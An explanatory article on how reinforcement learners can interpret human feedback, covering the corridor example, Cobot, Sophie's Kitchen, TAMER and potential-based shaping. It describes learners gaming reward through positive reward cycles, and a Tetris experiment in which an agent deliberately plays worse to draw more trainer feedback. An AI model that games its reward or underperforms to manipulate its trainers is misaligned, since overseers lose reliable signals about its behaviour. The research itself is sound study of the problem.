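# Human feedback to reinforcement learners: teaching rather than reward

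## Four ways to read "good" and "bad"

People can teach a machine by watching it act and telling it whether it did well. The trainer may press a button, speak a word or move a slider, and a computer turns the response into a number, positive for "good" and negative for "bad". These numbers, which researchers call evaluative feedback, rate a behaviour without showing or naming the right one. The trainer needs neither the skill to perform the task nor the programming skill to define success in code. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the trainer to a sports coach who cannot match the athlete's performance but whose comments often help.

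The difficulty is deciding how the learner should interpret the number. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues imagine an owner who wants her dog, Fido, to walk along a garden path into the house, and who gives him a biscuit for each step in the right direction. Fido could conclude that steps towards the house produce biscuits, or that his owner wants him indoors and gave him the biscuit to tell him so. Both conclusions lead to the same next step, but they can lead to different behaviour by the end of training.

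### A corridor of three tiles

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with agents that learn from reward, has exact terms for the differences between these conclusions. We can treat Fido's path as a corridor of three tiles, A, B and C, with home beyond C. His *state* is the tile he is on. In each state he chooses an *action*, left or right, which moves him one step in that direction, except that going left from A runs him into a wall and leaves him on A. His *policy*, written π, is the rule he uses to choose an action in each state, such as "always go right" or "toss a coin on every tile".

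A *reward* is a number that follows an action, and a reinforcement learner tries to maximize the sum of these numbers over time. In the corridor, entering home brings a reward of 1 and ends the walk. Every other step brings 0. Most learners also give less weight to later rewards, multiplying a reward by the *discount factor*, γ, a number from 0 to 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 on the next step, 0.9 one step later, and 0.81 two steps later. A learner with γ at or near 0 is *myopic*, meaning it picks the action with the best immediate signal and ignores what comes after. The states, actions, rules of movement, rewards and discount factor together make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such a task.

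How good is it to stand on a given tile? That depends on what Fido does next. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the discounted sum of reward that a learner can expect if it starts in state s and follows its policy from there:

V(s) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A dog that always goes right gets home from C in one step, so V(C) = 1. From B he needs two steps, so V(B) = 0.9, and from A he needs three, so V(A) = 0.81. No policy does better from any tile, so these are the optimal values.

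The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the same sum for a learner that first takes action a, whatever its policy would have chosen, and follows the policy only afterwards. Where each action has one certain outcome, as in the corridor,

Q(s, a) = r + γV(s′),

with r the immediate reward and s′ the state in which the learner lands. (Where chance plays a part, one averages the right-hand side over the possible next states.) If Fido steps left from B, he gets nothing and lands on A, so Q(B, left) = 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. The detour is no disaster, since he still gets home, two steps late.

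Subtracting one quantity from the other gives the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than what the policy in question would achieve on average from the same state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here A stands for advantage, not the tile. The advantage of stepping left from B is 0.729 − 0.9 = −0.171.

| Tile | V | Q for right | Q for left | Advantage of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
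| A | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.729 | −0.081 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | −0.171 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | −0.19 |

Fido does not need a map of the corridor to find these numbers. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate of Q for every pair of state and action and corrects it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The "max" is the highest estimate among the actions a′ available in the next state, and α, the learning rate, sets how far a single experience moves the old estimate. Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and α is 0.5. The first time Fido steps from C into the house, his estimate for going right on C rises to 0.5. The next time he steps from B to C, he receives no reward, but his estimate for going right on B rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, because the highest estimate at C is now 0.5. Over many walks, the effect of the reward at the door spreads back along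 the whole corridor.

### What a "+1" could mean

So far, whoever designed the corridor has supplied the reward. Now a trainer beside the path gives feedback instead. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) defines the learner's problem. The trainer has a *target policy* in mind, here "go right on every tile". The learner cannot see this policy and has no reward function to maximise, so it must learn the desired behaviour from the trainer's numbers alone. For example, when Fido steps from B to C, the trainer might send +1.

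He may take the +1 as reward, to be added to whatever else he can get. A learner that treats feedback this way is a *reward-maximising learner*. It credits the +1 to the step from B to C, adds 0.9 times the most it expects to collect from C onwards, and compares the total with the total for going left. It can therefore still choose an action that earned a scolding, if that action leads to enough praise later. This reading is practical because any standard algorithm, including Q-learning, will run unchanged with the trainer's numbers in place of the reward. It also has a long history in psychology, which Ho, Cushman and colleagues trace to the law of effect and to operant conditioning, the study of how reward and punishment shape what animals do.

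But the trainer may already have looked ahead. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, explain the difference between reward and value with a jar of honey. The taste of honey is a reward because it is part of the experience itself. Opening the jar tastes of nothing, but it has value because it leads to the honey. A trainer who says "good" when Fido steps onto C may well mean that the step was a good one, all things considered; she is surely not reporting that C is a pleasant tile. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built a learner called TAMER on this assumption. In their account, the trainer weighs an action's long-term effects before responding, so the signal is a complete judgment of that action. The learner should then use the +1 to raise its prediction of what the trainer will send for going right on B, and on its next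 visit to B take the action with the highest predicted signal, without adding up future signals.

Under this reading, the sign of the signal matters less than one might expect. A trainer who could report the exact action values in the table would send 0.9 when Fido goes right on B and 0.729 when he goes left. Both numbers are positive, but a learner that compares them still goes right. A reward-maximising learner given the same numbers would count future reward twice, because the 0.9 already includes the arrival home.

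There is a more roundabout way to use the signal, which is to ask what the trainer must want, given that she sent it. Ho, Cushman and colleagues illustrate this with a two-year-old who gets candy for using the toilet. The child might think that the toilet is a good way to get candy, or he might think that using the toilet must be correct, since his parents gave him candy for it. They call a learner that reasons in the second manner an *action-signalling learner*: it treats feedback as evidence about which action the trainer considers correct. Formally, it holds a probability for each policy the trainer might have in mind and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule,

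P(target policy | history) ∝ P(target policy) × product of P(feedback | state, action, target policy),

where the product runs over all the feedback so far. Suppose Fido starts undecided about tile B, and supposes that his trainer judges a step correctly nine times in ten. One +1 for going right lifts his probability that "right" is the correct action on B from 0.5 to 0.9. A second lifts it to about 0.99, and a stray −1 after that brings it back only to 0.9. What he should do with the +1, then, is revise a belief and take the action he now thinks most likely to be correct. The candy and the biscuit are not the point of the exercise for him. The calculation does require a guess about how the trainer behaves, and Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) make that guess explicit: in their algorithms, the meaning of feedback depends on the trainer's strategy as well as on the behaviour she is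 teaching.

The last possibility is that the +1 means roughly "better than how you've been behaving". Fido should then go right on B more often than he does now, without concluding that right is the best action available. Suppose he has been tossing a coin on every tile. His value on B under that policy is about 0.52, while a step to the right is worth about 0.66, so the step has an advantage of about 0.14. Once he always goes right, the same step has an advantage of exactly 0, so the trainer may stop praising it without having changed her mind about it. MacGlashan and colleagues model people's feedback as a measure of this advantage. Such feedback is *policy-dependent*, meaning that its sign or size for the same action changes with how the learner has been behaving. The other readings, at least in their simplest forms, assume that the same step from the same tile deserves the same signal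 throughout training.

The literature divides the field somewhat differently. Zhang and colleagues use two categories, feedback as reward and feedback as something like value, and put both the complete verdict and the comparison under value. They put Policy Shaping, an algorithm that counts how often the trainer has called an action right or wrong, under reward. An earlier review, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), describes the same algorithm as interpreting feedback as direct labels on the policy. The second description seems to fit better, because the algorithm treats its counts as evidence, using them to calculate the probability that the action is good.

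### Where the readings part

In some lessons, all four readings have the same effect on the learner. Ho, Cushman and colleagues give the example of a learner that only has to press one particular lever, once. Nothing follows the press, so the sum of all signals is just that one signal. Whether the learner takes "good" as payment, a verdict, evidence or a sign of improvement, it becomes more inclined to press that lever. An observer also could not tell from the lesson which reading the trainer had in mind.

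The four readings can lead Fido to learn different things when a task takes several steps. Suppose two trainers at the corridor both want Fido to go home from every tile, and Fido credits each signal to the step he has just taken. One trainer stays silent until Fido enters the house and then sends +1. A reward-maximising dog will learn the whole route from this signal alone, since this is the original corridor, with its values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. A dog that waits for a verdict on each step learns what to do on C but nothing about A or B. The same is true of a dog that looks for evidence (unless he has some theory of what silence means) and of one that looks for signs of improvement.

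The other trainer, Fido's owner, gives a biscuit (+1) for every step to the right and nothing for a step to the left. Dogs that take the signal as a verdict, as evidence or as a comparison now learn the correct action on every tile. But the reward-maximising dog may fall into a trap known as a positive reward cycle, because he can collect more biscuits by pacing between B and C than by going in.

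*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that the correct behaviour earns the largest sum of signals if the trainer sends 1 whenever the action matches the target policy and 0 whenever it does not. A learner that always matches collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, and each wrong action removes one term, so the target policy is the one with the largest sum. This argument only works if the series never ends. With γ = 0.9, the endless series adds up to 10, but a dog who walks straight home from A collects only 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, because the signals stop when he arrives. By taking the correct final step, he gives up every signal he might have earned afterwards. The argument therefore holds for tasks that go on for ever, such as keeping a pole balanced, and fails for tasks that end when the learner reaches a goal.

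How far ahead the learner looks also matters. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) points out that reward-maximising and action-signalling learners can behave differently only if the reward-maximising one takes future feedback into account. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that an action-signalling learner that stores the average signal it has received for each action in each state is the same algorithm as Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 and a learning rate of 1/n, where n is the number of times the learner has tried that action in that state. In such simple models, the learner's behaviour depends on whether it adds in the signals it expects later, not on whether the signal is called a message or a reward.

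The readings also predict different behaviour after the trainer leaves. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues describe a toddler who struggles to open a box while her mother smiles and encourages her. The mother has to leave, but the child keeps trying until the box opens. A child who only wanted the smiles would have no reason to continue. Similarly, if Fido treats biscuits as reward and goes on learning after his owner stops carrying them, his estimates drift back towards zero and the walk home loses its appeal, but if he took the biscuits as evidence of what she wants, he still has that evidence after they stop.

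Good teaching depends on the learner, since the trainer who sends a single +1 at the door suits one kind of dog and the trainer with the biscuits suits another. An *optimal teacher* brings a given learner to the target policy with the fewest examples or steps, or the fewest on average where chance plays a part. To do so, she has to know how that learner will change in response to each signal, which most people don't know about a dog or an algorithm.

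## Sophie's Kitchen and other early studies of how people use a reward button

The designers of some early systems let people give rewards without knowing much about how they would use them. One such system was Cobot, a program in LambdaMOO, an online community where people talked by typing. Isbell and Shelton (2001) describe in *Cobot* how users trained it. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine kinds of action, such as proposing a topic of conversation, introducing two users to each other or staying silent. Anyone present could type a command to reward or punish it, and a hug or a spank counted as a weaker reward or punishment. Over five months, 254 users responded to 3,171 of its 63,123 actions, or about one in twenty.

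A reinforcement learner should collect more reward as it improves, but Cobot's average reward fell, even from two users whose preferences its behaviour had come to match. The total amount of feedback, counting both praise and punishment, also fell, which suggests that users had mostly stopped giving feedback rather than turned against Cobot. Isbell's team suspected that some were bored and that others were satisfied and saw no reason to continue. A learner that treats feedback as reward cannot distinguish either of these from a decline in its own performance.

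### A robot that bakes a cake

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal studied how people use a reward signal when they have no other way to teach. They used Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game built at the MIT Media Lab. Sophie is a simulated robot who stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. The shelf holds flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a baking tray. She can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object, and she can hold only one thing at a time. To bake a cake, she has to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, pour the batter into the tray and put the tray in the oven. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006) lists one successful sequence of 28 actions. The kitchen has about 10,000 possible states, with two to seven actions available in each.

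Sophie learns by Q-learning, the algorithm from Fido's corridor, with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.75. The game itself gives a penalty of 0.04 for every step short of the goal and a penalty of 1 for a disaster, such as putting the eggs in the oven, which also sends her back to the start. With that discount factor, a reward of 1 for the finished cake would be worth only about 0.0004 at the first of 28 steps, so signals along the way matter a great deal. Sophie learns to maximise reward, and the algorithm credits each of the trainer's numbers to her last action.

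The trainer sends these numbers with the mouse. Dragging up makes a green box for a positive message, dragging down makes a red box for a negative one, and the size of the box sets a value between −1 and 1. Sophie keeps acting while the trainer drags. The trainer can also start the drag on a particular object to show that the message is about it. The algorithm ignores which object was chosen, but the game records it, which gave the researchers some evidence of what people meant.

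Eighteen people played. They rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, so they were not complete novices. They were told that they could send Sophie feedback but could not give her commands. They trained her for as long as they thought necessary, then received between $5 and $10 depending on how much of the cake she could bake alone. All but one succeeded. A software error interrupted four sessions on the first day, so some analyses cover only the 13 people who finished the task.

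### Rewards for actions not yet taken

If people had used the object messages as feedback, those messages should have been about the object Sophie had just handled. For eight participants, fewer than half of the object messages were. In interviews, many people said they were pointing out an object they wanted her to use next or leave alone. Others said they had never understood what an object message was for.

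To check the first explanation against behaviour, Thomaz and colleagues looked at rewards given to the empty bowl and the empty tray on the shelf, where a reward could not be praise for a past action. Both objects start on the shelf, and no sensible way of making the cake involves putting either back there empty, so a positive reward must mean something like "pick this up". Flour would have been a poor test because some people liked Sophie to put it away after use. Fifteen of the 18 participants gave rewards to the empty bowl or tray on the shelf.

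Q-learning treats such anticipatory reward as feedback on the action Sophie just took. Suppose she mistakenly puts the empty bowl back on the shelf, and the trainer sends +1 on the bowl to mean "no, take that one". If all her estimates start at 0 and we ignore the step penalty, the algorithm raises the value of putting the bowl back to 0.3 and leaves the value of picking it up at 0. The next time Sophie holds the empty bowl in front of the shelf, she is more likely to repeat the mistake.

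It is unclear how common this is outside the bowl-and-tray test. The 15 of 18 figure is a count of people, and ordinary rewards aren't labeled with the action they concern, so we can't tell from the logs how much of the other feedback was also about future actions. The instructions may also have encouraged people to point at objects, because they explained an object message as "this is what I'm talking about".

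People also respond to a learner's actions early when they teach without a mouse. In *How people talk when teaching a robot*, Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues (2009) found that people talking to a robot did not wait for it to finish an action before they spoke. Kim and colleagues divide this speech into direction, given before the action, guidance, given while the robot is showing what it intends to do, and feedback, given after the action. In *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, Knox, Breazeal and Stone (2012) redesigned the TAMER learner to accept feedback on intended actions as well as past ones. A robot that can learn this way can be corrected before it does something bad, much as people scold a dog that is plainly about to misbehave.

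### Why so much praise?

On average, 69.8% of a participant's rewards to Sophie were positive. Most participants already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. This counted against Thomaz and her colleagues' initial explanation, that Sophie was getting more praise because she was improving.

People may have felt bad about punishing Sophie, or they may have wanted to encourage her as well as correct her. Some said in interviews that they thought positive feedback would help her learn better. People may also have given up on punishment because it seemed to have no effect. When a trainer punishes a Q-learner, the algorithm changes an estimate, but nothing visible happens until the learner returns to the same state, which can take a long time.

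How to interpret the bias toward praise depends on which explanation is right. If people are being polite, a weak "good" might be meant as criticism, and the learner could correct for that. If they are encouraging the robot, some of the praise contains no judgment of the action. If they have stopped punishing a robot that seems not to notice, part of the bias comes from the robot's design and might shrink with a different one. The percentages alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Whatever the cause, a surplus of praise makes it easier for a reward-maximising learner to fall into a positive reward cycle like Fido's pacing between B and C.

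Thomaz tried to make the effect of punishment visible. In a later version of the game, Sophie responds to a negative message by reversing her last action where she can, for example by putting down what she just picked up. Thomaz reports that this change significantly improved learning in an experiment with human trainers. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal argue in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* that negative feedback is both a comment on the past action and a statement about what should happen next. If so, a learner that treats −1 as simply the opposite of +1 loses information about what to do next.

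### Trainers adapt to the learner

People sent Sophie more feedback as training went on, although the researchers, knowing what had happened with Cobot, had expected less. The average over a whole session was 0.77 rewards per action. The ratio rose over the first three quarters of training, and by then many people were approaching or passing one reward per action. Participants said they gave more once they realised that their feedback was helping, even though Sophie did not react to it at once. Many described her as learning in stages, with sudden large improvements. That is a fair description of how Q-learning looks from outside, since its results often appear only after a failure has sent the learner back to the beginning.

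Thomaz and her colleagues conclude that people formed a mental model of the learner and changed their teaching to suit it. The object messages support this well. Many people tried them early and then stopped, and several remarked correctly that the messages did not seem to work, since the algorithm ignored the object. The rising ratio is weaker evidence. If people praise readily and punish reluctantly, a robot that is improving will get more feedback even if their mental model of it stays the same.

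The rise doesn't contradict the decline that Isbell's team saw, because the settings differed. Sophie's trainers came to a laboratory for one session, with a clear goal and a payment that depended on the result, while Cobot's users dropped in and out of a chat room over five months and nobody scored their training.

Thomaz also tested whether a learner could improve the teaching by showing more of its internal state. In this version, Sophie looks at the objects she is considering before she acts, so a long series of glances means she is undecided. Players who could see these glances gave less guidance when she had few options, and more when she had many, than players who could not. Trainers apparently focus their effort where the learner needs it if they can see where that is.

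### More than one button

The version with the glances already had a second channel, which Thomaz added because so many people had tried to steer Sophie with rewards. Right-clicking an object draws a yellow square around it, meaning "pay attention to this". Sophie waits 1.5 seconds before each action for one of these messages. If she gets one, she chooses at random among the actions that involve the object. Otherwise she chooses by her estimates as before. Ordinary feedback still updates those estimates after the action.

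Thomaz compared non-expert players who had both channels with players who had feedback only:

| Average per player | Feedback only | Feedback and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Training trials needed | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions needed | 816 | 368 |
| Trials ending in failure | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Different states visited | 124 | 63 |

Guidance roughly halved the training Sophie needed. With guidance, she also spent 72% of the time in states that lie on a reasonably direct route to a finished cake, compared with 60% without it. All these differences were statistically significant on one-tailed tests.

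Guidance gives Sophie a great deal of new information, so the second button may not have worked only by removing misplaced rewards from the first. At the start she faces five objects on the shelf and can also turn left or right, which makes seven possible actions. A yellow square on the bowl narrows these to one. Thomaz's other test suggests that this information helps by itself. She trained 20 agents on a simplified version of the task, half of them with guidance, and gave one correct reward or punishment after every action in both conditions, so there were no misplaced rewards to remove. Guidance still cut the number of actions from about 152 to 93. The non-expert players gained more, 55% against 39%, but they were teaching a harder task, so the difference does not show how much a cleaner reward signal contributed.

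The evidence for cleaning up the signal is more direct in the case of encouragement. Thomaz and Breazeal's *Socially Guided Machine Learning* proposed a third channel so that people could cheer Sophie on without rating any particular action. According to *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), a later study by Thomaz and Breazeal found that people with an encouragement button were less inclined to use the evaluation channel for encouragement. The remaining feedback then fitted the algorithm's assumptions better, and the learner performed better. Cederborg and colleagues give no figure for the size of the effect, but the result favours the view that some of the praise in the original experiment was encouragement, since people moved it to a separate button when they had one.

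A single button may mislead us about how people would choose to teach. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues mention an experiment by Kaochar and colleagues in which teachers could give feedback, demonstrate a task, explain concepts by example, or test the pupil. None of the teachers used feedback alone, and the feedback they gave nearly always followed another kind of teaching.

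### Does it matter whether the pupil is learning?

In a 2012 study, Knox and colleagues controlled what trainers believed about the learner and how it behaved towards them. The learner was a TAMER agent playing Tetris, in which falling pieces have to form solid rows. The agent chose where to put each piece, and the trainer judged the placement with two keys, one for positive and one for negative feedback. Repeated presses strengthened the signal, up to 4 in either direction. The researchers froze each agent at regular points in its training and had it play 20 games, counting the rows it cleared. The trainers were undergraduates at the University of Texas at Austin, and they too gave more positive than negative feedback.

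In one experiment, researchers told 27 students that they were teaching the agent and another 30 that they were critiquing a recording of an agent learning. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents played about equally well. For each measure, a Bayesian analysis showed that no difference was over four times as probable as a difference. The researchers had expected a difference but disagreed about its direction. Most thought the teachers would make less effort once the agent was playing reasonably well, while others thought they would pay closer attention.

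The experiment gives no sign that people behave differently when they think no pupil is there to receive their feedback, though one might expect them to if feedback is a message to a pupil. I would hesitate to read much into this, because the instructions for both groups were to press a key whenever the agent made a good or bad move, which amounts to rating nearly everything. Feedback was so frequent that Knox and colleagues changed the wording for their other experiment, telling trainers to respond only if they felt it necessary.

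That experiment asked whether an agent can draw more feedback by playing badly when its trainer goes quiet. The agent kept a running measure of how often the trainer responded, with heavy weight on the last few moves:

a ← 0.2a + 1 after a response, or 0.2a after a silence

b ← 0.2b + 1 in either case

frequency = a / b

After a long run of responses, the frequency is 1. One missed response lowers it to 0.2, and a second lowers it to 0.04. The lower the frequency, the more likely the agent was to choose a placement that it ranked as mediocre or worst. Thirty students trained this agent, and 19 trained one that always made the move it ranked best. Another 30 trained an agent whose bad moves followed the record of a trainer in the first group, so it played badly just as often but not in response to its own trainer.

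Across the whole sample, feedback frequency did not differ significantly between the groups. The agents that always played as well as they could ended up playing better than those in the other two groups. Knox and colleagues then looked only at trainers whose agents had learned to play fairly well, reasoning that a deliberately bad move stands out only if the usual moves are good. These trainers gave more feedback to agents that reacted to silence than to agents that always played as well as they could, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

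This evidence seems too weak to establish the causal link the researchers claim between misbehaviour and a teacher's attention. The filter kept 16 of the 19 trainers in the best-effort group but only 10 of the 30 in each of the others, partly because excluding one trainer also excluded the matched partner. Since the agent's lapses affected how well it learned, selecting trainers by their agents' success undoes much of the benefit of assigning them at random. Even among the successful trainers, the extra feedback did not produce better players. Trainers may have given it mostly on poor moves, which teaches an agent little about choosing between good ones, or the lapses may have frustrated them and made their judgments worse.

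The experiment suggests a way to find out why feedback dwindles. If the learner gets worse, a trainer who stopped out of fatigue should stay quiet, but one who stopped because the learner was doing well should start again. Cobot's records cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the Tetris result is only weak evidence for the second. MacGlashan and colleagues later based their learner on the second explanation, treating the decline in praise as a sign that feedback depends on the learner's current policy.

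## TAMER and the problem of positive reward cycles

The agents in the Tetris study learned through TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). Knox and Stone designed it to let people teach tasks for which nobody had written a reward function. Cobot and Sophie treated people's signals as reward, but a TAMER agent learns to predict those signals and takes the action with the highest predicted signal.

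### How TAMER learns

We can write the predicted signal for action a in state s as Ĥ(s, a). In Knox and Stone's first version it is a weighted sum,

Ĥ(s, a) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

where the *features* f₁, f₂ and so on are numbers that describe the state and the action, and the agent learns the weights w₁, w₂ and so on. In Tetris, the features record how a placement changes the board. On every time step the agent goes through the same routine:

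1. It adds up the signals that have arrived since the last step. Call the total h.
2. If h is 0, it leaves the weights alone, because a silent trainer may be distracted or may have walked away satisfied.
3. Otherwise it works out the error, h − Ĥ(s, a), for the action it has just taken, and adds α × error × fᵢ to each weight wᵢ, which brings the prediction closer to h.
4. It looks at the new state and takes the action with the highest Ĥ.

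This is supervised learning, which fits a function to labelled examples. Here the actions are the examples and the trainer supplies the labels. Suppose Fido has a separate feature for each action on each tile, and α is 0.5. When the trainer sends +1 for going right on B, Fido's prediction for that step rises from 0 to 0.5, and a second +1 raises it to 0.75. His predictions for A don't change, whereas in Q-learning value spreads back along the corridor.

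The agent also never needs to try actions at random. If it does something unwanted, the trainer punishes it until its prediction for that action falls below its prediction for another, and the agent switches. Knox and Stone found this sufficient in both of their tasks, though they note that it fails if there are good actions the trainer doesn't know about.

Timing the feedback is harder. In Tetris, a person has time to judge each placement before the next piece lands. Knox and Stone's other task was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough momentum to reach the top of one. The car acts about every 0.15 seconds, and people need at least 0.2 seconds to respond, so the action the trainer liked is over by the time she presses the key.

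TAMER therefore divides each signal among several recent actions. Each action's share is the probability that the trainer was responding to it:

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, taken over the stretch of time the action lasted

Here x is the time before the key press, and f is the probability density of the trainer's delay. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. If the trainer presses the key just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, since it began only 0.15 seconds ago. The action before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each. The agent then sums the features of these actions, weighted by their credits, and learns from the total as if it described a single action.

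On a companion website, Knox and Stone explain how to turn Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm closely related to Q-learning, into a TAMER agent. The main steps are to set the discount factor to 0, replace the reward with the trainer's signal, skip the update when the trainer is silent, and always take the action with the highest estimate. These steps show that TAMER is a myopic learner, so the case for it depends on whether a learner can safely ignore the future.

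### Why Knox and Stone left out the look-ahead

Their main reason was that the trainer has already looked ahead. In *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) give the example of checkers. An ordinary reinforcement learner gets a reward of 0 until the game is over, and then has to work out which of its moves lost the game. A human trainer can punish a bad move at once, even if it loses no pieces, because she knows where it leads.

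Knox and colleagues had two further objections to treating a trainer's signals as part of the environment's reward. First, the reward in a Markov decision process depends on the present state and action, whereas a person's signal arrives late and may concern something the agent did several steps ago. Second, people change their standards. Someone teaching a dog to touch a circle on a wall first praises it for approaching the wall, then only for touching the wall, then only for touching it higher up.

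They call all of this conjecture. The point about standards is also a problem for TAMER, which likewise fits a function of the present state and action. They responded by using a learning method that gives recent signals more weight. But this method has a drawback, as MacGlashan and colleagues later saw a robot trained with TAMER forget what it had learned.

### Results in Tetris and Mountain Car

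Nine people trained Tetris agents for the 2009 paper. They practised for two runs, and Knox and Stone report the third, alongside published results for programs that learned from the game's score:

| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
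| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER was by far the quickest to become a passable player, but it then stopped improving. Most trainers gave no more feedback after the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. A year later, in *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping*, Knox and Stone mention an improved version whose scores were, anecdotally, five to ten times as high. That would still leave it far behind the programs that had played thousands of games.

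In Mountain Car, 19 people trained TAMER agents for three runs of 20 attempts each. Knox and Stone compared the second and third runs with two versions of Sarsa(λ), one they had tuned to do well over 3 attempts and one over 20. The TAMER agents reached the top faster than the 3-attempt version throughout. They beat the 20-attempt version for the first five attempts, then did about as well. Agents with the five best trainers consistently beat both versions, while agents with the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-attempt version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

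These results show that people can teach a myopic learner quickly, but not that myopia is the reason, because Knox and Stone didn't give the same signals to a learner that looked further ahead. When they later did, the outcome depended on a flaw that we can work out using the corridor example.

### A loop that pays

Suppose Fido's trainer gives +1 for every step to the right, including the step home, which ends the episode. This time she also gives −0.5 for every step to the left. This is sensible teaching, since she praises every correct step and reprimands every wrong one, and a myopic dog will learn to go home from every tile.

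Now let a reward-maximising dog stand on C. If he goes home, he collects 1 and the walk is over. If he steps back to B, he loses 0.5, but from B he can step to C again for +1, and then repeat the whole manoeuvre. Pacing for ever is worth

−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (−0.5 + γ) / (1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.9, this comes to 0.4 / 0.19, or about 2.1, more than twice what he gets for going home. So he paces and never enters the house, even though he has understood his trainer's signals perfectly well as a source of reward.

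He goes home only if 1 is greater than (−0.5 + γ) / (1 − γ²), which rearranges to γ² + γ < 1.5 and holds when γ is below about 0.82. The trainer could also punish him harder. If a step back costs p instead of 0.5, the same algebra shows that he goes home when p is greater than γ² + γ − 1:

| Discount factor | Value of pacing when a step back costs 0.5 | Penalty needed to send him home |
|---|---|---|
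| 0.5 | 0 | none |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 24.6 | 0.97 |
| 1 | no limit | 1 |

The further ahead the learner looks, the closer in size the penalty for a step back must be to the praise for a step forward. A bigger reward at the door would also work when γ is below 1, but it would have to be more than 2.1 at γ = 0.9 and nearly 25 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 no finite reward is enough, because the total reward from the loop grows without limit.

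Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012) was the first paper to connect this problem with human feedback. It calls such a loop a positive circuit. The problem requires a task that ends at a goal, a learner that gives weight to future reward, and some sequence of actions that returns to its starting point with a net gain in feedback. Most tasks that involve moving about contain many loops, and people's preference for praise makes it likely that at least one of them yields a net gain. Sophie's trainers had that preference, and Knox and Stone found it in their own records too. Of the 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in two earlier experiments, 45 gave more praise than punishment in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight whose Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more praise than punishment.

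### Extra rewards that cannot create loops

Designers of reinforcement learners already knew about such loops. They often add rewards to speed up learning, which is called *reward shaping*, but the learner can end up collecting these rewards instead of completing the task. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a learner that has to ride a bicycle to a distant goal. If the designer adds a reward for staying balanced, the learner may ride in circles, since turning towards the goal risks a fall. A robot footballer that gets a reward for touching the ball may keep touching it instead of trying to score.

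Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer assigns every state a number, Φ(s), called its potential, and for a step from s to s′ adds the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is safe because the extra rewards change the return of every path from s₀ by the same amount, whether the path goes straight to the goal or round in circles. Their discounted sum begins γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + …, and every term except −Φ(s₀) cancels, provided the potential is 0 wherever the task ends. The best policy therefore stays the best.

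In the corridor, we could set the potential to 0 at home, −1 at C, −2 at B and −3 at A. With γ = 0.9, the shaping reward is then 1.1 for a step from B to C, −0.8 for a step back from C to B, and 1 for the step home. Pacing between C and B for ever, starting at C, gives a discounted total of (−0.8 + 0.9 × 1.1) / 0.19 = 1, the same as the shaping reward for going home. The original reward at the door therefore makes going home the better choice.

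Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any addition that does not have this form can make a wrong policy optimal in some task. Wiewiora later showed, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that a learner receiving additions of this form makes the same updates as one that receives nothing extra but starts with the potentials built into its estimates.

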